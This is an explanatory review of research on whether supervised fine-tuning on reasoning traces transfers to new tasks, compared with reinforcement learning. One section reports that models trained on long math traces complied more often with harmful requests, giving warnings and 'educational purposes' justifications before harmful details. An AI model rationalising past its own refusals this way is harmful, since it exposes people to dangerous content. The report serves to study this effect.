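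These results show that SFT can make a student stop following instructions to change a rule it was trained on. They are weaker evidence about long traces, because the card students trained on short answers that listed the cards, their values and a formula, with no exploration or checking. Without the initial SFT, every RL run on the card game failed because the reward program could not score the model's rambling responses. The RL gain also depended on repeated attempts with feedback from a checker. Accuracy under the new card rule rose by 5.99 points with ten attempts per problem, but by only 0.48 points with one.

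To check whether their SFT data was too narrow, Chu and colleagues added failed attempts and the checker's messages to the prompts. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorization is inherent in SFT. But this change made only the attempts more varied, and the card rule was still the same in every example.

### Instructions that never varied

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether the unchanging rule was the cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the models learned to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", and the test prompts assigned numbers, letters or symbols to these moves. As in the original study, accuracy collapsed under the new instructions, except for one model on the card game.

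To find out what the students had learned, the researchers built a fake test. The prompt gave the new instructions, but the scoring program still applied the old ones. On Sokoban, the students did about as well on this test as on familiar problems, so they could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the new instructions.

An instruction that is identical in every training example doesn't help predict the answer, so a student can ignore it without increasing the loss. Lin and colleagues removed this shortcut by giving the four moves new random names in each Sokoban example and varying the values of the face cards. Trained with the same loss function as before, the students did much better with instructions they had never seen, and their scores on the fake test collapsed.

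Varied instructions did not help the students solve harder puzzles, such as those with larger grids or five cards instead of four. Training on worked solutions did, and students trained on both varied instructions and worked solutions matched or beat RL. However, the solutions came from a Qwen3-8B model that had gone through RL on the same tasks, so the students may have been copying methods that model learned through RL. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also report in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that SFT can generalize as well as RL, given enough data from a suitable source.

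The fixed instructions explain why SFT failed, but not why RL succeeded with the same instructions. One likely reason is that RL trains a model on its own outputs and so changes it less. Lin and colleagues cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that SFT moves a model further from its starting point than RL does and makes it forget more.

### From mathematics to programming and science

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the argument with long traces in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. Their main student model was Qwen3-14B-Base, which had no instruction training. They trained it for eight passes over 20,480 mathematics traces from Qwen3-32B, all with correct final answers, then tested it on mathematics and on subjects absent from the training data.

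They also trained copies of the student on three other datasets of about the same size. One kept only the short solution that follows each trace. Another, from a collection called NuminaMath, paired the same problems with short human-written solutions of mixed quality. The third contained long traces for the arithmetic game Countdown.

| Test | Before SFT | Long traces | Short solutions only | NuminaMath | Countdown traces |
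|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8% | 95.1% | 82.4% | 74.8% | 91.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 66.0% | 17.0% | 14.0% | 41.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5% | 55.1% | 40.3% | 20.4% | 43.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 44.1% | 63.3% | 48.3% | 38.4% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 61.8% | 74.4% | 69.1% | 59.0% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 52.8% | 61.3% |

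Some improvement was to be expected, because a model without instruction training loses points by answering in the wrong format or failing to stop. Training on the short solutions helps separate this effect, since it taught the student to answer the same problems but gave it no exploration to copy. Most of the transfer came from the long traces, because the short solutions account for only about 4 of the 19 points gained on GPQA-Diamond and 3 of the 18 on LiveCodeBench.

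Transfer also worked from programming to mathematics. A student trained on programming traces scored 66.9% on LiveCodeBench. It scored 60.3% on AIME 2024, not far below the 66.0% scored by the student trained on mathematics. The researchers found similar results with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and with other random seeds.

The results don't show that the student learned to reason from the traces. A base model may already have seen similar reasoning in pretraining, so SFT could have taught it to use an existing ability more often. Either possibility contradicts the conclusion that imitation teaches only the appearance of reasoning. The study also provides little evidence about how SFT affects a model that can already follow instructions, since such a model has more abilities that SFT could weaken.

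### Stopping in the dip

When Ren and colleagues trained the same student for a single pass, they reproduced the usual evidence against SFT. Math scores improved substantially, but other reasoning scores rose only slightly and some general abilities declined. With further training, scores on several of these tests dipped, recovered and ended above the starting level. A researcher who stopped during the dip would have concluded that SFT doesn't transfer.

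The researchers also tested whether repeating examples works better than adding new ones. All three runs below made 640 updates.

| Examples | Passes | Examples per update | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| About 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| About 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

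The first two runs processed the same total number of examples, but the one that repeated a small set eight times scored 13 points higher on GPQA-Diamond. If SFT mainly made the model memorize its examples, more repetition should have reduced transfer. More variety also helped, though the third run processed eight times as much text as well. Repetition may be less useful before RL, since Kang and colleagues found that going beyond two passes did not further improve accuracy after RL.

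Long responses can be a sign that training is incomplete. Response length rose sharply at first, and the longest responses tended to coincide with the lowest scores. At this stage, the student model explored one unproductive path after another. Responses became shorter as accuracy recovered, and correct ones contained more phrases that signal checking. This kind of pseudo reasoning, in which the model explores at length without progress, can therefore be temporary.

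Too much training eventually caused harm. Scores held steady or improved over sixteen passes with a gradually falling learning rate, but when the rate was doubled and never lowered, scores dropped on most tests, including mathematics, and responses grew longer again. A developer can't use response length alone to decide whether to continue training, because both undertrained and overtrained students write long responses.

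The vision-language students that lost accuracy on VLAA-Thinking had made about one pass over their data, so this dip may account for some of the lost accuracy. This is a guess, because those students were smaller, most had already been instruction-tuned, and nobody has reported results after more passes.

### Data and students that prevent recovery

The student trained on NuminaMath gained little from more training, and its programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. Ren and colleagues blame the quality of the solutions, many of which skip steps. But the solutions also differ in style from the model-written ones, which could matter just as much. A survey by Yu and colleagues cites a finding by Chandra and colleagues that traces paraphrased by a language model can be better for training than human-written ones, even when the paraphrases contain errors.

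The Countdown results are harder to reconcile with the third premise. Those traces contain only trial and error with a few numbers, with no geometry, algebra or science, yet training on them raised the student's AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7%. Training on the short solutions to real mathematics problems raised it to only 17.0%. The student must have gained something from the way the traces try an approach, check it and go back.

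This transfer depended on the student model. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than the main student but weaker reasoning. Fine-tuning it on Countdown traces raised its AIME score only from 1.7% to 2.3%, while mathematics traces raised it to 16.7%. The researchers suggest that habits such as backtracking help only if the model already knows enough about a subject to apply them.

Within the Qwen3 family, transfer grew with model size. Training on the mathematics traces raised the 8-billion-parameter model's GPQA score from 39.7% to 48.5%, but its programming score only from 29.1% to 31.0%. The smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) gained little or got worse on every test. It wrote long responses throughout training, which fits the claim that a student model can copy the length of a trace without learning to use it.

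Small students may need more data. DeepSeek's smallest student, which is about the same size, beat GPT-4o on AIME 2024 after training on about forty times as many examples. Ren and colleagues also cite *Through the Valley*, which found that training on a limited number of long traces lowered models' mathematics accuracy and that training on more traces restored it, especially in larger models.

### When persistence transfers to harmful requests

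Long traces can also teach habits that a developer doesn't want. Ren and colleagues tested three student models on 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 rate the responses. All three complied much more often after training on long mathematics traces. Training on short solutions to the same problems had a much smaller effect, so the mathematical content was not the main cause.

Before SFT, the models often refused in a sentence or two. Afterwards, they tended to begin with warnings, write that the request could serve "educational purposes", and then give the harmful details. A phrase-matching program found such justifications in 67.3% of the main student's responses after training on long traces, 31.0% after training on short solutions and 6.3% before training. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the program counted any response with more than two matching phrases,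 and longer responses have more room for them.

The researchers suggest that the student learned to keep looking for a way past obstacles and treated its own refusal as another one. If so, this is also a case of transfer from imitation. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the exploratory part of the traces caused most of the harm. It doesn't identify which habit in that part was responsible.

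### Two teachers with equally correct traces

Correct traces from different teachers can produce very different student models. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* compared traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b for the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Trained on R1 traces | Trained on gpt-oss traces |
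|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The students trained on R1 traces did worse despite a much lower training loss, at 0.2 to 0.3 compared with about 0.6. It would be easy to conclude that closer imitation makes a worse reasoner, but losses on different texts are not comparable. If $q$ is the distribution of the training traces and $\pi_\theta$ is the student, the expected loss is

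$$H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on how predictable the traces are, and the divergence measures how far the student is from them. Suppose one teacher's traces have an entropy of 0.05 per token and its student has a loss of 0.25, while another teacher's traces have an entropy of 0.50 and its student has a loss of 0.60. The divergences are 0.20 and 0.10, so the student with the higher loss imitates its teacher more closely. In the experiment, R1's traces did contain a larger share of almost certain tokens.

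The researchers attribute the difference in accuracy to how the teachers explore. R1 often switches to a new idea before working out the last one, while gpt-oss follows a line of deduction further, and the students learned these habits. Two interventions support this explanation. Deleting random steps from the traces before training severely hurt performance with gpt-oss traces but had little effect with R1's, so R1's traces contained many unnecessary steps. When the researchers removed the R1 traces that branched most often, average accuracy rose by up to 3.6 points, even though the student trained on fewer examples.

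Longer training did not close the gap between the teachers, and neither did raising the response limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens for the three students that could use it. Undertraining therefore can't explain every disappointing result of SFT.

### Whether the student can continue the trace

A trace may also be correct but too difficult for a particular student to follow. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, measure this with prefix recovery. They give the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and sample four continuations from each point. The recovery score of trace $y$ for student $s$ is the share of all 12 that reach the correct answer:

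$$R_s(y) = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{f \in \{0.25,\,0.5,\,0.75\}}\ \sum_{k=1}^{4} V_{f,k}$$

Here $V_{f,k}$ is 1 if continuation $k$ from fraction $f$ is correct and 0 otherwise. If one of the four continuations from the first fraction is correct, two from the second and all four from the third, the score is 7/12, or 58%.

The researchers used the same 1,000 traces for three Qwen3 models. The smallest model was likely to succeed on half of them (the "robust" traces) but not on the other half (the "fragile" traces).

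| Student | Average recovery | Gap between robust and fragile traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 71.0% | 46.0 points |
| 1.7B | 85.5% | 25.8 points |
| 4B | 91.9% | 14.4 points |

For the smallest student, the gap was 65.7 points when it saw a quarter of the solution and 23.4 points when it saw three quarters. The student could often finish a fragile solution from a late point, but not from the early steps. Training on such a trace teaches it to imitate steps it may be unable to use, which could help explain why the smallest of Ren and colleagues' students copied mainly length.

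However, the score doesn't isolate the ability to follow a trace, because a larger model may recover simply by solving the problem without help. Separating the two would require a comparison with no prefix. The study's evidence about training is also limited. It compares SFT with a method that matches the teacher's full distribution over next tokens, and that method's advantage over SFT is larger on fragile traces (15.8 points) than on the others (8.8 points). This suggests that ordinary SFT is a poor way to use traces a student can't continue, but it doesn't show that prefix recovery predicts how well an SFT student will transfer.

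### The right format with the wrong facts

A student that learns a method may still lack the facts it needs. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated the two with an artificial task. The "facts" were 25 tables that assign a random digit to each pair of digits, so a model can only memorize them. The "skill" was combining several lookups in a branching calculation, where the model must return to an earlier result. At the start, the student knew 20 of the tables and could do only straight chains of lookups.

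After on-policy distillation from a teacher with the extra skill, students solved 79.1% of problems with unfamiliar branching structures, compared with 0.7% for a control. After distillation from a teacher that knew the other five tables, they correctly answered only 13.1% of single lookups in those tables and 0.5% of chains. In one example, the student laid out every step correctly and passed each result to the next step, but wrote 0135 where the table gives 8135.

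This looks like the medical students whose fluent explanations contained false claims, but the training method was different. On-policy distillation usually minimizes the reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}})$, which weights each token by the student's own probability. If the student gives the right digit almost no probability, leaving it out adds almost nothing to the loss. SFT reduces the forward divergence, which weights each token by the teacher's probability, so a missing fact adds much more.

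Tang and Yang tested the forward divergence on the teacher's own text, a setup close to SFT. Accuracy on the new facts rose to 54.1% for Qwen3-4B and 93.0% for Gemma-2-2B. Imitation can therefore teach facts, at least when the training text contains them. A medical student model asked about a disease its training text doesn't cover may apply a familiar form of explanation to facts it hasn't learned.

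### Software bugs that weakened SFT

Some of the evidence against SFT came from faulty software. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) examined papers that report better results from combining SFT and RL in a single stage than from SFT followed by RL. They found two bugs in widely used training programs.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that several other programs rely on. To save memory, developers often split the examples for one update into small batches and add up their gradients. When DeepSpeed kept the optimizer in the computer's main memory, it gave the optimizer only the first batch's gradient. With eight batches per update, the model would learn from an eighth of the data. The other bug, in OpenRLHF and similar programs, averaged the loss within each batch and then averaged the results. If one batch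 has 1,000 tokens and another has 9,000, each token in the short batch counts nine times as much as each token in the long one.

| SFT of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in OpenRLHF | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3% |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1% |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4% |
| Both fixed | 54.0% |

With the software bugs fixed, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0% on mathematics, compared with 53.2% for the best combined method. One of the competing papers had avoided the bugs but used a learning rate ten times lower for its SFT baseline, which lowered accuracy about as much as the bugs did. This fits the finding that long traces need more training than researchers often give them.

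The bugs don't overturn the card and navigation results. Limozin and colleagues audited work on combined methods, and nothing in their paper indicates that the bugs affected Chu and colleagues' experiments. Ren and colleagues used verl, a training program that doesn't depend on DeepSpeed. The corrected results also include a case where reasoning failed to transfer. After SFT on 46,000 mathematics traces, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 24.6% on GPQA-Diamond, about the same as guessing, and RL on the same problems raised this to 40.6%. The limit of 8,192 tokens per response may have cut off some of the SFT model's answers, but a student model specialized in mathematics may also have had less scientific knowledge to reason with.

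### Where the argument fails

The evidence is consistent with the first premise, since none of the successful students needed a different loss. But the conclusion does not follow from the second premise. Students rely on a surface feature when it holds throughout the training data, as the card values did, and small students may learn only to copy the traces' length. But a capable base model that trains for long enough on varied, correct traces can learn something that improves its answers in other subjects.

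Whether the third premise holds depends on what counts as a surface feature. A memorized card value fails as soon as the rule changes, but the habit of trying, checking and going back, learned from an arithmetic game, helped with competition mathematics and science. Either that habit is a surface feature that transfers, or the student learned more than surface features.

All these experiments measure transfer by final answers, so they can't show that the steps are valid. In the medical, arithmetic and maze experiments, right answers often came with invalid steps, and a student that improves on graduate science questions could have the same problem. Ren and colleagues counted phrases that signal checking and backtracking, but those counts don't show whether the checks were sound. The team has released its models and intermediate checkpoints, so other researchers can grade the steps.
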